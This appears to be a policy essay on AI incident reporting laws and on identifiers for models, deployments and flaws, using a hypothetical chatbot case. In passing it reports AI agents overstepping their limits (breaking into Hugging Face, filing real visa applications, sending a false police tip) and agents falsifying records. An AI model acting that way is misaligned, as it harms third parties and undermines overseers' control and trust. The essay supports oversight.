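New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define an incident essentially as California does. The text New York's legislature first passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reasons and a short statement, but again not the version.

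No federal law clearly requires developers to report when an AI agent escapes its limits. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. The government's position changed quickly in October, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. One model had been practising on a copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications there over two separate months.

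The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports the demand for disclosure. Hoefer adds that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

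On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The practices include collecting and keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, they also call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. These practices would help identify a model version, but companies can ignore the advice. The definition also excludes the Brackwell case, because a chatbot that gives bad cleaning advice hasn't compromised its operator's rules or safeguards.

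The table compares the legal duties with a much older one for cars. It leaves out the federal process for AI because Michael's rules are not settled.

| Rule | Starts | Version | Configuration | Deployer | Are individual reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, draft form | In practice, December 2027 | Yes | No | Only if the deployer files the form | No |
| EU Article 55 with the Code | August 2025 | "The model involved" | Partly | No | No |
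| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | No | Only whether the use was internal | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No | No | No |
| US order on automated driving | June 2021 | Yes | Partly | If the operator has to report | Yes, with parts withheld |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

A good reporting form doesn't help if companies don't have to report the incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

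Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could cite either condition as grounds for not reporting a case like METR's finding that agents had falsified some records, which might otherwise qualify.

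The argument in California is therefore mostly about what SB 53 should cover. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing a broader bill and signing this one. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In Europe, lawyers disagree about what the existing law requires. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform arguably causes none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. The Code of Practice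 sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, so a company that follows the Code may have a deadline for an event that the Act doesn't clearly cover.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to that article to support their doubt, although it reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident.

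Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

Companies have also been slow to report when they could choose the timing. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics site, and then did so through a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to confirm publicly that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

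GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would settle many arguments about thresholds. It would also make later report counts much higher than earlier ones, so anyone comparing years would need to know when the rule changed.

### The OECD's optional fields

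If every government designs its own incident report form, someone will have to work out how the forms correspond as well as link the incidents. The OECD has proposed a common list of 29 criteria to prevent this. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance on Article 73 that it seeks to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

Two of the 29 criteria identify the system directly. Number 8 is the "name and version" of the system or product, and number 9 is the organisation that developed "and/or deployed" it. Neither is mandatory. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists seven mandatory criteria: the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A valid report could therefore explain how an AI system caused an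 injury without naming the system or any company.

The date and country are optional too. In the earlier worked example of record linkage, agreement on the date was the strongest evidence in the table, so a database without dates would lose its best field for finding duplicates.

The OECD has reason to keep the mandatory list short, because anyone can report under the framework. A long form might put off a victim who doesn't know which model was running. But a form can require an answer and still accept "unknown". An editor could then tell whether the victim didn't know the version or skipped the question.

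Even with all 29 criteria filled in, linking a report to a model and deployment would take some work, because the name and version share one free-text box (criterion 8), as do the developer and deployer (criterion 9). "Tern 3", "Corvane Tern v3" and "Ask Brackwell" would all be acceptable answers to criterion 8. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more criteria mandatory, so a regulator could require criteria 8 and 9 from companies but not from the public. The steps to reproduce the incident, which are also optional, would help engineers more than criterion 8 or 9.

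### How it works for cars

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, already links several company reports to one event. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable tables.

The tables for crashes reported up to June 2025 include the vehicle's make, model, year and partial identification number. They also have separate fields for the versions of the automated system, its hardware and its software. No public database has nearly this much detail about a chatbot.

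One crash can take up several rows because two companies may have to report it and companies also send updates. Each row has its own report number and version number, and rows about the same crash share a "Same Incident ID". Researchers can count these identifiers instead of rows to avoid most of the duplication found in the OECD monitor. A "Same Vehicle ID" links reports about the same car.

The order's weak point is that it lets companies claim confidentiality for the system version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In those tables, Tesla typically withheld all three, while Waymo's written accounts are public. NHTSA still receives the withheld information, so it can look for a faulty software release. Outsiders can see that two crashes involved the same car model but often can't tell whether the cars were running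 the same software.

NHTSA also has an easier job than an AI regulator would. Every car already has an identification number when it crashes, and the crash happens at a specific time and place. Ask Brackwell has no such number, and the customer's conversation ran partly on his phone and partly on Corvane's computers.

### What should have a number?

Several proposals would give AI systems something like a vehicle identification number. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a talk at a workshop run by the US standards institute NIST, suggested linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems. These registries describe a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the techniques it uses and who is responsible for it. Investigators could then use an incident report to look up the system's history, or find all the reported incidents linked to a system. The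 EU's draft form is an early version of this idea because it includes a registration number, but only high-risk systems will have one.

A registry entry for Ask Brackwell would identify the deployer and the product, but it wouldn't show which version answered on 2 March unless someone updated the entry with every change. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier with information about the system attached. They compare this to identifying a particular aircraft as well as its type. Instance identifiers are most useful for agents that make payments or contact strangers, because the people affected may never have chosen to use the agent and can't say whose it was.

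NIST has since begun to examine how existing methods for identifying software users could apply to agents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists work on sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. GovAI recommends attributing agents' actions more reliably.

Version stamps are a simpler option. A stamp is a short code, stored with each answer, that identifies the weights and settings that produced it. In 2023 OpenAI added such a code to its API so that developers could tell when the configuration behind a model had changed. The company can show the stamp to the user, keep it in the logs, or both. A user can capture a visible stamp in a screenshot, but anyone can crop or fake it. A stamp in the logs is more reliable, but the user needs the company's help to check it.

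The server that produced the answer has to write the stamp, and the stamp has to include more than the model's name. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a stamp reading only "Sonnet 4" would have been the same on affected and unaffected answers.

People sometimes suggest copying the numbering system for software vulnerabilities, which Turri also gives as an example. Those numbers identify flaws, while the AIID's numbers identify events. CVE-2021-44228, for instance, is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Attackers exploited it at many organisations, and all those attacks share the one number. A flaw can also have a number before anyone has exploited it.

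AI incident reporting would need separate identifiers for at least the system, the event and the flaw. If Tern 3's weights caused the bad advice at both Brackwell and Oldmere, there were two deployments and two incidents but one flaw. If Brackwell's catalogue caused one incident and Oldmere's system prompt caused the other, there were two flaws. Flaw identifiers are the hardest to assign because someone must first find the cause. It's also harder to tell when a flaw has been fixed. Programmers can often show that they have removed a software bug, but new training might only reduce a model's dangerous answers from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 50,000.

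### Ask Brackwell with identifiers

Here is how the Brackwell case could go if a law required registration, stamps and reports. No current law does all of this.

1. In January, Corvane publishes an identifier for the weights of Tern 3, T-300. Any further training creates a new identifier, even if the product keeps its name.
2. Brackwell registers its chatbot as D-417. The public entry names Brackwell, Corvane, the product and its purpose.
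3. Whenever Brackwell changes the system prompt, a filter or the catalogue, its software saves a dated copy of the configuration and calculates a code from it.
4. On 2 March the chatbot answers the question about the drain. Corvane's server creates a receipt with a request number, the time, T-300, D-417, its own settings and Brackwell's configuration code. Both companies keep it, and the customer sees the request number under the answer.
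5. The customer complains and quotes the number. Both companies must now preserve the conversation and the related logs, so Corvane can't delete them on 1 April.
6. Brackwell and Corvane each file a report. Both reports contain the request number, so the regulator's computer joins them under one incident number, I-88, without any match weights.
7. The regulator publishes I-88 with T-300 and D-417. An AIID editor adds these numbers to the database's own entry, which already includes the two news articles.
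8. The registry lists the other deployments of T-300, including Oldmere's. Corvane can warn those companies while its engineers test the saved weights with Brackwell's configuration and without it.

The editor in step 7 still had to work out that the two articles were about I-88. Journalists won't always know or print an incident number, so databases built on news will continue to need ordinary record linkage. The linkage is easier, though, because each article has to be matched only to one official entry with a definite date and company names, instead of to another vague article.

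How much this helps depends on how often people include the numbers. Only about a fifth of European reports on biological medicines include a batch number. If AI reports included an incident number at the same rate, independently of one another, two reports about the same incident would both have it only 4% of the time, so the number alone would link few pairs. Finding the version is easier, because only one report has to include it. If an incident has five reports and each has a 20% chance of including the version, the chance that at least one does is 67%. In practice the chance would be lower, because journalists who copy from each other leave out the same facts.

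### Secrets, privacy and altered models

Companies may object that identifiers would reveal trade secrets. This objection is weak for the name of a released version, because the EU already requires version identifiers in public training summaries. Even an unreleased model could be given an arbitrary number, which would reveal only that two incidents involved the same model.

The system prompt is more sensitive, but nobody has to publish it. In step 3, Brackwell's software could calculate the code with a hash function. Changing one character of the configuration produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the configuration from the code. If a court later obtains the saved copy, it can recalculate the code and check that Brackwell hasn't edited the prompt. (Brackwell should add a secret random number before calculating the code, or an outsider could test guesses at a short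 prompt.)

Regulators can also see secrets that the public can't. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers technical information about general-purpose models, authorities may request only what they strictly need and must protect trade secrets. The experience with cars suggests that a law should list what companies may withhold and leave the version off that list.

Privacy conflicts more directly with keeping logs. Under the Code of Practice, companies keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but they can't know in advance which conversations will matter. Keeping every conversation for that long would create a huge store of private confessions and medical questions. If companies delete everything after 30 days, though, the logs may be gone before anyone discovers the harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model sent a false tip to the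 Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September.

A compromise is to keep the receipts for years but delete each conversation after a few weeks unless someone complains about it. If each receipt takes up 200 bytes, the receipts for Tern's 100 million conversations a year would fill about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A customer who complained after three months could still learn which version had answered, but not what it had said. The receipts should leave out users' names, and each conversation should get a new number, since a permanent number for each user would let companies track people across websites.

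Models with open weights are a harder case because anyone can download one, retrain it and run it on a private computer without stamping its answers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run a system, because the original developer often can't observe incidents with these models. In the Brackwell case, this would put the duty to stamp answers on whichever company ran the weights. The AI Act wouldn't always help, because, as amended in July 2026, it exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

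A hash of the published weights would let an honest company prove that it was running an unaltered copy. A mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had given the weights harmful extra training or only compressed them to save memory. None of this would expose a criminal who runs an altered model in secret. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and anyone who released such a worm would be unlikely to register the model behind it.

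Small deployers object to the cost. A village shop with a chatbot can't employ someone to maintain a registry entry and calculate configuration codes. But most small deployers rent both the model and the chatbot software, so their suppliers could do nearly all of this automatically, as Corvane's server does in step 4. The shop would register once and forward complaints. Small companies that run their own models don't have such suppliers, and lawmakers could reasonably give them a simpler form. Matias and Zhang similarly call for infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting.

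Better identifiers also increase the legal risk to the company that files a report. As Hoefer points out, a candid report is valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to show what the company knew and when. GovAI recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report. Such protection could cover penalties for the report itself and still let an injured customer sue. If it also blocked those lawsuits, the Brackwell customer would bear the loss so that the regulator could get better data.

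The last objection is that a precise number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. If the public entry for I-88 shows only T-300, readers will blame Tern 3, even if the fault was in Brackwell's catalogue. A complete entry would list every component in use and mark the suspected ones, as European drug reports do. The EU's draft form similarly states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. Brackwell's entry would list the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the catalogue tool, and would mark the catalogue as a suspected cause only once someone had found a mistake in it.
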